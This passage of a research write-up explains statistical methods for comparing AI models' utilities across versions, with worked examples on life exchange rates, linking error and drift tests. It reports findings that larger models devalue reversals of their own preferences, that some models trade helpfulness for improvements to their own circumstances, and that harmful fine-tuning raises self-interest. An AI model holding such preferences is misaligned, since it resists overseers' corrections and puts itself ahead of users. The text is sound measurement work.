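N_i / N_j = e^((b_j − b_i) / a)

Now change the scale by replacing every utility U with cU + d, where c is positive. The curve's a becomes ca, and each b becomes cb + d. The exponent turns into

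((c b_j + d) − (c b_i + d)) / (c a) = (b_j − b_i) / a

and the rate is the same as before. Choice noise cancels too, because halving the noise multiplies both the gap in b and the slope a by 2. Two versions' exchange rates are therefore comparable without any linking, which makes them attractive for tracking values.

Their weakness is that a appears in the denominator of an exponent. Suppose a model's utility for saving one life in country Y is 0.3 higher than its utility for saving one life in country X, and all spreads are 1. The table shows two versions that have this same gap but respond differently to the number of people saved.

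| | Version with a = 0.1 | Version with a = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Picks 1 life in Y over 1 life in X | 58% | 58% |
| Picks 1,000 lives over 1 life in the same country | 69% | 84% |
| Lives in X that equal one life in Y | 20 | 4.5 |

Both versions pick Y over X equally often when the numbers are the same. Only the sensitivity to quantity changed, so the last row alone would wrongly suggest that the later version is far less biased against X. The first column also shows that a 20-fold rate can come from a mild preference. The version in that column barely favours Y, but it responds so weakly to numbers that it takes 20 lives in X to make up the difference.

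Small errors grow in the same way. If the gap of 0.3 has a standard error of 0.05, its 95% range is about 0.2 to 0.4, so the rate lies between 7 and 55 when a is 0.1, and between 2.7 and 7.4 when a is 0.2. Smoothing also biases the rate upward, because it shortens the long gaps used to determine a by more than it shortens the short gap between countries. If it shortens the long gaps by a quarter and leaves the short gap unchanged, the 4.5-fold rate becomes 7.4-fold.

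When the two goods have different slopes, the exchange rate between them depends on quantity. Suppose the slope a is 0.1 for good i and 0.15 for good j, and one unit of each has the same utility. Then 100 units of j have the same utility as 1,000 units of i. Mazeika and colleagues combine forward and backward comparisons into one rate per pair of goods, which can't represent this dependence.

A researcher can find out whether the sensitivity or the preference changed by comparing both with a third utility gap, between two outcomes unrelated to lives or countries. For each version, the researcher divides the utility of a tenfold increase in lives, a × ln(10), by this reference gap, and then divides the gap in b by it too. If the first ratio doubled between versions and the second stayed the same, the sensitivity to numbers rose relative to the other two gaps. This conclusion is only as reliable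 as the reference gap, but the exchange rate alone can't show which of the two changed.

Some studies already use a natural unit, such as dollars. To measure patience, Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and found the later amount at which a model picks each option half the time. Noise doesn't move that point, and dollars are the same for every version, so discount curves need no linking. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026) similarly measures how much compensation models think a one-hour delay deserves in different countries. It finds that models differ both in their answers and in how much the wording of the prompt affects those answers. It also notes that unequal rates aren't automatically unfair, because wages, living costs and the real cost of a delay vary between countries.

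### The dispute over GPT-4o's rates

The best-known exchange rates are those Mazeika and colleagues published for GPT-4o in 2025. They calculated that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It ranked American lives below Chinese lives, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. They describe the rates as morally concerning biases and add that the model may deny such a preference if asked directly.

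A reader who reran the experiment with the team's code argued that the numbers depend heavily on the question's framing. Each option in the original prompt mentions only the people saved, so the reader added who dies. The table shows how GPT-4o valued one life relative to a Japanese life or an atheist's life under both wordings.

| Group | Compared with | Original wording | Deaths stated too |
|---|---|---|---|
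| Nigerian | Japanese = 1 | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American | Japanese = 1 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim | Atheist = 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian | Atheist = 1 | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The number of American lives that equalled one Japanese life fell from about six with the original wording to 1.7 with the new wording, but the order of the groups didn't change. The reader concluded that the ranking may be consistent across framings but the sizes of the utilities are unstable.

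The curve also allows a check that neither side of the dispute made. If the new wording had only made GPT-4o more sensitive to the number of people, the logarithms of all the rates would have shrunk by the same factor. The factors were close for nationality, at 3.3 for Nigerian lives and 3.6 for American ones, but for religion they were 1.8 and 5.6. Greater sensitivity to numbers may therefore explain most of the change in the nationality rates, though an even shrinking of every gap between countries would look the same. Greater sensitivity can't fully explain the change in the religion rates unless measurement error is large.

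The reader's explanation was that GPT-4o treats the options as news. News that someone was saved from malaria in Nigeria is good, but the same news about someone in the United States also suggests that malaria has spread there, which is bad. A model could therefore prefer the first message without valuing American lives less. The paper's first author replied that the prompts are deliberately about states of the world implied by news, but that they mention terminal illness, which occurs everywhere, so the news shouldn't reveal anything else about the country. The team had also added the phrase "who would otherwise die" to rule out the effect of differences in health care, and the sizes of the utilities hardly changed.

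The author conceded that the utilities needn't match exactly, because stating who dies describes a different state of the world. The author also conceded that letting a model reason before it answers brings the rates much closer to 1. A researcher who tested an old version without reasoning and a new one with it would therefore probably see apparent bias fall, regardless of whether the model's values had changed.

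Another reader objected to the step from fitted curves to the phrase "willing to trade off". The phrase suggests that GPT-4o would count one Japanese life as ten American ones when advising on a war or comparing charities, which the experiment didn't test. The author answered that the logarithmic curves fit very well, and that the team excluded the cases where they didn't. A good fit shows that the curve describes the model's answers to these questions, but it isn't evidence about decisions with more context, where the reframing experiment suggests that the rates could be quite different.

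The reader and the author also disagreed about how to fit the logarithmic curve. The team first estimates a separate utility for every quantity and then fits the curve to those utilities. In the rerun, the first step sometimes gave $600,000 a higher utility than $800,000, which the reader attributed to estimation error. The reader proposed building the curve into the choice model. The author preferred separate utilities because they allow a check on whether the curve is right. There is a good case for doing both when comparing versions, first checking the curve with separate utilities and then estimating its parameters a and b directly from the choices, with standard errors for each.

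### Rates for newer models

In October 2025 a blogger applied a similar method to newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast. GPT-5 valued white lives at about a twentieth of the lives of other racial groups, which it valued nearly equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. Only Grok 4 Fast valued lives roughly equally across both race and sex. In most models the gap between men and women was smaller than the gap between racial groups, although GPT-5 Mini valued one woman's life as much as about four men's.

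Most of these figures can't be compared with GPT-4o's to tell whether the values of language models have shifted. The GPT-4o rates above are for nationality and religion, so they include nothing to compare with a rate between racial groups. Religion allows the best comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked religious groups in a similar order to GPT-4o, while DeepSeek V3.1 ranked atheists lower than GPT-4o had. A difference in order is meaningful because, if the slope a is the same for every group, changing it can't reorder the rates. A difference in size alone could come from a difference in a.

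The pattern across several rates is more informative than any single rate. A change in *a* multiplies the logarithm of every rate by the same factor, so it can't turn groups that are all spread out into groups that are mostly equal with one far below. If GPT-4o's answers to the same questions about race showed all the groups spread out, GPT-5's pattern would show a real change in how the groups compare.

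The rates also depend on how the categories are worded. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued "undocumented immigrants" more than any other immigration category and "illegal aliens" less than all but one, although both terms describe the same people. Training that changed how a model responds to loaded language could therefore change the rates without changing which people the model would help.

A sound comparison of two versions would use the same categories, wording, quantities and reasoning setting. It would report the rates along with a, b and the choice shares at equal numbers for each group.

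### Correlating preferences with features

A researcher can compare the kinds of outcome each version prefers instead of comparing single outcomes. If each outcome has a score for some feature, the correlation between the scores and the utilities doesn't depend on the utility scale's zero or unit. Mazeika and colleagues scored outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Larger models strongly opposed coercive power, while their moderate liking for non-coercive power didn't change with size.

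They built a similar measure of corrigibility, which is a model's willingness to accept changes to its values. For a pair of outcomes, they added a third describing a future in which the model's preference between the two has reversed. They then correlated the size of the current preference with the utility of the reversal. This correlation was more negative in larger models, which means they more consistently gave lower utility to reversals of stronger preferences. Noise pulls correlations towards zero, so lower noise in larger models may explain part of these trends. The flat result for non-coercive power suggests that lower noise doesn't explain all of them.

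Anthropic uses this approach to compare versions of Claude. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a set of 3,600 tasks, of which 3,170 came from patterns of real use. The other 430 covered special topics, such as harmful requests and tasks that let the model choose its own subject. Anthropic offered each model pairs of tasks and told it to complete the one it preferred. Anthropic then computed an Elo rating for each task over 50 rounds of a Swiss tournament, which pairs tasks with similar records. A language model judge scored every task on seven features, including difficulty, harmlessness, helpfulness and agency.

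Mythos Preview's ratings correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the correlation seemed to rise with capability. Mythos Preview was also the only one of the four models whose ratings had a significant positive correlation with agency. We can make these comparisons without a common scale, but a correlation can rise even if the preference it appears to measure stays the same.

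Suppose a version's utility for a task is the sum of two uncorrelated parts: its preference for difficulty, with a standard deviation of 1, and all its other preferences, with a standard deviation of 2. The correlation between utility and difficulty is 1/√5, or about 0.45. If the next version has the same preference for difficulty but its other preferences weaken to a standard deviation of 1, the correlation rises to 0.71. A reader would conclude that the preference for hard problems had grown, when only the other preferences had changed.

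Lower noise would have the same effect, and Anthropic reports evidence that noise fell. In a related experiment, it asked each question 30 times with different wordings and orders, and counted how often a model disagreed with its own majority answer. The most recent models were the most consistent, and Mythos Preview disagreed with its majority answer 8% of the time. Difficulty also correlated with complexity (0.83) and novelty (0.76) across the tasks, so it is hard to tell from the ratings whether a model likes tasks because they are hard or because they are new.

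Correlations also do not detect uniform shifts. All seven would stay the same if a new version's utility for every task rose by the same amount relative to doing nothing, or if every preference doubled in strength.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, one model released with two levels of safeguards, adds a measure that avoids some of these problems. The team wrote families of tasks that vary in one feature while the rest of the request stays fixed, then recorded how often the model preferred each task to those in a fixed reference set. The preference slope is the average change in this rate per unit of the feature. Mythos 5 had the steepest slope for difficulty of any model tested, slightly steeper than Mythos Preview's.

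Varying one feature at a time separates the effect of difficulty from that of novelty. The full curves show that every model preferred slightly warm requests to both insulting and flattering ones, and that for every model the win rate rose with difficulty and then fell for the hardest tasks. Because these curves rise and then fall, a correlation or an average slope could be close to zero even if the feature strongly affects the model's choices.

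But a slope in win rates still depends on the scale. Suppose one more point of difficulty adds half a unit of utility to a task that is level with the reference tasks. With a noise of 1, its win rate rises from 50% to 64%. With half the noise, it rises to 76%, so the slope nearly doubles although the preference is the same. Dividing one feature's slope by another's removes most of this effect, as long as the win rates stay well away from 0 and 100%. Comparisons with a fixed reference set also can't reveal uniform shifts, because a gain shared by all tasks cancels out. If only the reference tasks lost value, every family would appear to have gained.

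Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 splits agency into freedom over the result and freedom over the method. Mythos 5.1, like Mythos 5 and Opus 5, liked freedom over the result, and it liked freedom over the method slightly more than earlier models did. A single agency score would have combined the two. Anthropic doesn't claim to know why such preferences differ between versions. It notes that character, tone, welfare and awareness of being tested could all affect the results, and that it can't yet separate their effects.

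The share of choices between two fixed kinds of option is the simplest scale-free measure in these documents. Mythos 5.1 chose improvements to its own circumstances over greater helpfulness in 25% of trades, compared with 27% for Mythos 5 and 41% for Opus 5. Noise can change the size of a majority but can't reverse it. If all the trades were alike and the models had the same values, noise in Mythos 5.1's choices would have to be a third of that in Opus 5's to explain the difference between 25% and 41%.

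The wording of the question strongly affected these shares. In the Mythos Preview tests, Opus 4.6 chose such improvements over minor help to a user 47% of the time when the question was neutral, 80% when the prompt mentioned Anthropic's welfare team, and 90% with a note that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. The order of the models was the same under every wording. Models can also differ in the reasons they give for a choice. When Mythos 5 chose an improvement for itself, it argued in 73% of cases that the change would also benefit users, more often than any earlier model. When Anthropic excluded replies with that argument, the model's average willingness to choose such improvements over helpfulness fell by 14 percentage points.

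## Measuring the error that linking adds

Even a link based on carefully chosen anchors contains error from three sources. The first is sampling, since asking a version the same questions again would give slightly different fitted utilities. Collecting more replies reduces this error but not the other two. The second is drift, since each anchor's utility may change a little between versions. The third is the choice of anchors, since when anchors drift by different amounts, the link depends on which ones the researcher picked.

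### The link error

PISA, a survey that compares the school performance of 15-year-olds across countries, links each round to earlier ones through questions that the rounds share. The OECD's *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014) points out that a different set of shared questions would have produced a slightly different link. It treats the questions as a random sample of all those it could have used, and calls the resulting uncertainty linking error. Robitzsch (2023), in *Linking Error in the 2PL Model*, gives the formula in its simplest form:

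link error = τ / √I

where I is the number of anchors and τ is the standard deviation of their shifts, meaning the differences that remain between their old and new values after linking.

Suppose six anchors have shifts of +0.35, +0.30, +0.10, −0.10, −0.30 and −0.35 in old units. Their standard deviation is 0.3, so the link error is 0.3/√6 = 0.12. At the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, an apparent change of less than about 0.24 in any other outcome may come from the link alone. Using the t-distribution, because six anchors give only a rough estimate of τ, raises this limit to 0.31.

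The formula treats each anchor as a separate piece of evidence. PISA questions come in units, such as several questions about one text, and the OECD stopped using this method after Monseur and Berezner showed in 2007 that it ignored those units. The newer formula measures how much the average shift varies between units. If the six anchors above were two sums of money, two sporting events and two scientific discoveries, in that order, the three averages would be +0.325, 0 and −0.325, and the link error would be 0.325/√3 = 0.19 instead of 0.12. Ten anchors about money therefore give much less evidence than ten anchors about different subjects.

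Norway's average PISA score in mathematics rose from 495 in 2003 to 498 in 2009. The two averages have sampling errors of 2.38 and 2.40, and the link error is 1.99, so the standard error of the rise is √(2.38² + 2.40² + 1.99²) = 3.92. The rise is smaller than its standard error and therefore not significant.

An error in the link affects every score in the same way. If it makes all the 2009 scores two points too high, every country appears to improve by two points, but the gaps between countries stay correct. If a link between two model versions puts the zero 0.2 too low, all 500 outcomes seem to gain 0.2. With enough replies, this one error could produce hundreds of statistically significant false gains. A researcher who finds that nearly every utility rose slightly should suspect the link before concluding that the utilities really increased.

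The formula also misses any shift that all the anchors share, because linking removes it before anyone measures the spread. And anchors aren't a random sample, since the researcher picks them for their expected stability. Robitzsch answers a reviewer's similar objection about exam questions by saying that the imagined larger population of questions is only a statistical tool for describing how much the result varies with the questions used. This is fair, but for language models it means that the link error describes only how much the result would vary with other anchors of the same kind.

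Published link errors don't all measure the same thing. *An examination of the linking error currently used in PISA* (2024) notes that PISA changed how it calculates link error in 2015. According to Robitzsch, the new figure comes from reanalysing the earlier round's answers and no longer measures how much the result varies with the choice of questions.

### Outcomes far from the anchors

The PISA link of 2012 only shifts the zero, but a link between two model versions must also convert the unit. In mean/sigma linking, the unit A multiplies an outcome's distance from the average of the anchors. An error in A therefore hardly affects outcomes near that average but can badly distort those far from it. Robitzsch finds the same pattern for test scores, where uncertainty about the unit matters more for percentiles further from the middle.

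A rough formula for outcomes, which is not in the paper, follows if each anchor's drift is unrelated to its position on the scale:

link error at distance D = (τ/√I) × √(1 + D²/s²)

Here D is the outcome's distance from the anchors' average and s is the standard deviation of the anchors' utilities, both in old units. The table uses the same six anchors and assumes s is 1.5.

| Distance from the anchors' average | Link error | Change that the link alone could produce |
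|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| 7.5 | 0.62 | 1.22 |

In the running example, shutdown ends up at −3, which is 4.5 below the anchors' average if that average is 1.5. The link error at this distance is 0.39. The fall of 2 is about five times as large, so it would still stand out, but a fall of 0.7 would not. Anchors spread twice as widely would cut this error to 0.22, as long as they aren't so extreme that regularisation determines their utilities.

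These formulas suit simple linking methods. For a robust method or a joint fit, the researcher can use the jackknife, which repeats the whole link with a different anchor left out each time. The link error is then √((I − 1)/I × Σd²), where d is how far the result moves when one anchor is left out. In the six-anchor example, leaving out one anchor moves the zero by between 0.02 and 0.07, and the link error is again 0.12. In Robitzsch's simulations, the jackknife performed about as well as the best of the formulas he tested.

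### More replies or more anchors

The total error combines both kinds:

total error = √(sampling error² + link error²)

Suppose each fitted utility has a standard error of 0.1 in old units in both versions. The sampling error of a change is then √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. For an outcome near the anchors' average, including the linking error of 0.12 gives a total error of √(0.14² + 0.12²) = 0.19.

Sampling error also affects the anchors, so part of their spread isn't drift. Robitzsch shows how to subtract the sampling error. Here the drift is √(0.3² − 0.14²) = 0.26, so it accounts for most of the spread. Collecting ten times as many replies would lower the total error from 0.19 to 0.12, but even unlimited replies would leave 0.11. Doubling the number of anchors without adding replies would lower the total error only to 0.17. In this example, adding replies helps more at first, and adding anchors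 becomes more important once sampling error is small.

### Linking a version to itself

A null comparison tests the whole procedure on a case where the true change is zero. The researcher puts all the questions to one version twice and links the two sets of replies as if they came from different versions, so every apparent change is an error. With the standard errors above, the largest apparent change among 500 outcomes would typically be about 0.45. If the largest of 500 changes between two different versions were 0.4, it would therefore be unremarkable.

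A null comparison gives a lower limit on the linking error because it excludes anchor drift, which can't occur between two samples of the same version. Changing the wording between the samples makes the test harder and more realistic, since utilities also vary with the setting in which a model answers.

Researchers have run several partial versions of this test. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry rankings of films to five independent runs of each model and requires an average rank correlation above 0.80 between runs. This correlation shows whether the order is stable but not how far the utilities move. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) repeats some forced choices after three to four weeks and reports the share of answers that match. Nutter and colleagues refitted their models' utilities to 1,000 random resamples of the data,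 using the same resampled pairs for the models they compared. Resampling shows how much decisiveness depends on the sampled items, but it doesn't replace asking the questions again.

The test is still necessary when the temperature is set to zero. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that repeated runs can still differ because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic or because the provider has updated the model. It also warns that caching, where the provider returns a stored reply instead of generating a new one, makes the model look more consistent than it is.

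When a researcher compares several later versions with the same old version, extra replies from the old version are worthwhile because its sampling error enters every comparison. Jerry Kaplan measured this effect in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026). Half of the variance in the modified models' scores was common to all of them with a single sample of the reference model, but the share fell to 12% with two samples.

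### Kaplan's test with known doses

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, applied the same approach to changes in behaviour. He measured how often a model gives an acceptable answer, which he calls the aligned rate, so his results are percentages and do not need linking. His study is still the most useful example for work on utilities because he measured his method's error before using it.

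He tested two small open-weight models. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering, while Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning phase. One set of 30 questions, each in six wordings, tested for self-interest, defined as seeking more resources or access than the task needs. A second set of the same size tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and a third contained 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified the answers.

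For the null test, every model answered every question twice. Across 40 model configurations, the two self-interest rates typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the average difference was 0.6. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created changes of graded strength by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varying the share of subtly harmful answers from 0% to 100%. He compared each model with the one trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning itself has side effects. Even training on correct answers lowered Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 percentage points. The table shows the change in the self-interest rate, in percentage points.

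| Harmful share of the training data | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not tested |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not tested |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed unaffected until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights showed an effect that grew steadily with the share of harmful data. Measurements of the model's internal activity matched the results with reasoning off. When 75% of the data was harmful, an internal measure of power-seeking had moved 71% as far as it did when all of the data was harmful.

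Part of the gap could be a ceiling effect. Qwen gave acceptable answers about 97% of the time with reasoning on, which left little room for differences between models to show. Converting the rates to the normal scale used in Thurstonian models, a step not in the paper, removes most of this compression. After the conversion, the shift at the 75% dose is about 0.14 with reasoning and 0.98 without it, so the ceiling explains only a small part of the gap. Comparing utilities only with reasoning on could miss a change in the same way.

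### How small a change could the test miss?

A result of "no significant change" means little unless the researcher says how large a change the test could have missed. Kaplan therefore reports the minimum detectable drift, the smallest change that a study would find 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are needed for significance and 0.84 ensure that the estimate passes that threshold in 80% of studies. For self-interest, the minimum detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off. Detecting a change of 5 points in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions instead of 30, because halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

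The second figure, the equivalence bound, describes a result after the study. It is the smallest symmetric range around zero that contains the whole 90% interval of the estimate. For Qwen at the 75% dose with reasoning on, the interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound was 2.9 points. For Llama trained on correct advice, the estimated change from the unmodified model was −2.2 points but the bound was 8.6, so this is much weaker evidence of stability.

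Kaplan treats a bound of up to 5 points as small, but he acknowledges that he didn't set this limit before taking the measurements. A researcher studying utilities should set the limit in advance, because it is easy to choose a generous one after seeing the result. Suppose the estimated change in an outcome is −0.1 old units with a total error of 0.19. The 90% interval runs from −0.41 to +0.21, so the bound is 0.41. Whether this counts as "no change" depends on what a difference of 0.41 would mean for the model's choices.

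The bounds also apply only to the conditions of the test. The Qwen model with a bound of 2.9 points was 30 points worse when it didn't reason. Kaplan lists other limits, including that both models were small, that he induced the changes deliberately, and that he didn't test closed models or providers' own updates. An overall score can also hide changes. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the average didn't change significantly, even though self-interest fell by about 18 points.

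### Planting a shift in the utilities

Kaplan's doses are known shares of harmful data, but nobody can say in advance how many points a 50% dose should move a model. For utilities, a researcher can introduce a shift of known size without any training. The following method is a suggestion, not a published procedure.

The researcher samples one version twice, the second time at half the temperature. If the model answers in one word without reasoning, this doubles every gap in a Bradley–Terry fit. The researcher also swaps the labels of shutdown (S) and the books (M) in the second set of replies. Suppose the first sample gives utilities of 0 for "nothing changes" (N), 1 for M, 2 for the saved house (K), 3 for the saved life (L) and −1 for S, and the second gives 0, −2, 4, 6 and 2 in the same order. A correct link should multiply the second scale by 0.5 and show that S rose by 2 and M fell by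 2. Mean/sigma linking with N, K and L as anchors recovers these values, apart from sampling error.

If the researcher leaves M among the anchors on purpose, the unit comes out at 0.35. S then seems to rise by 2.5, and N, which didn't change, by 0.8. Repeating the test with smaller planted shifts shows how small a change the procedure can reliably detect, and using several bad anchors shows how many it can tolerate. Relabelling can't imitate some effects of real training, such as a change in how the model reads a description, so fine-tuning an open-weight model in graded amounts, as Kaplan did, is a useful second test.

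### When one name covers two models

These checks assume that the old version has not changed by the time the researcher returns to it. The provider keeps a closed model's weights on its own servers, so the researcher can identify the model only by its name.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared their October 2025 results with an earlier benchmark's August results for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model OpenAI offered developers as "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour. In October, the proportions were roughly reversed. GPT-4o scored about the same both times, which suggests that the test hadn't changed. A provider can replace the model behind a name ending in "latest",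 so such a reversal can happen without any announcement.

A dated model name should be safer than an undated one, but the model behind it may still change. In *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, Liu (2026) used the August 2024 release of GPT-4o to judge the answers of another model, which then favoured the answering strategies that GPT-4o had preferred. Liu measured how strongly preferences learned on one kind of task carried over to another. This effect averaged 1.18 across eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that OpenAI had updated the model without announcing it.

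The evidence doesn't establish that. Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary's server, not directly through OpenAI. When he repeated the experiment through another service on 27 June, the strong effect returned in all five runs. The paper also lists a replication through the official service as completed in one place and as not attempted in another. An effect of exactly zero in every run could equally come from a fault in the connection or the software. But whatever the cause, a researcher who had used the June replies as a reference would have found a dramatic change that had nothing to do with a new release.

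Researchers should therefore store every reply from the old version, with the date, the settings and the service they used. Before collecting more replies from it, they should repeat some of the old questions and compare the answers with the stored ones. If the difference is larger than in the null comparison, the new replies don't belong to the same reference. Running an open-weight model alongside each time also helps, because if its utilities change as well, the procedure has probably changed. Fixed weights aren't a perfect control, since Kaplan's readings of the unmodified Qwen differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

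### A procedure

1. Choose the anchors, the linking method and the largest change that will count as negligible before collecting replies from the new version. Group the anchors by subject, so that the link error can allow for anchors that move together.
2. Run the null comparison on both versions, with the same questions, settings and number of replies as in the real study. If a model can reason before answering, do this with reasoning on and with reasoning off. If far more than 5% of the outcomes change significantly, the standard errors are too small.
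3. Plant shifts of known size, together with a known change of unit, and check that the method recovers them. Include some shifts in extreme outcomes, where errors in the unit matter most.
4. Link the real versions in several ways, such as a joint fit with a noise parameter for each version, mean/sigma and a robust method. Repeat each link with one subject's anchors left out at a time.
5. Report the range of results as well as the standard error. If three methods put the fall in shutdown at 1.7, 2.0 and 2.4 units, the disagreement between them is part of the uncertainty, and no single method's standard error includes it.
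6. Give the smallest detectable change, which is 2.8 times the total error, for outcomes at different distances from the anchors. With the six anchors and standard errors used above, it is about 0.5 old units near the anchors' average and 1.2 at shutdown's distance of 4.5. For every outcome that shows no significant change, give the equivalence bound.
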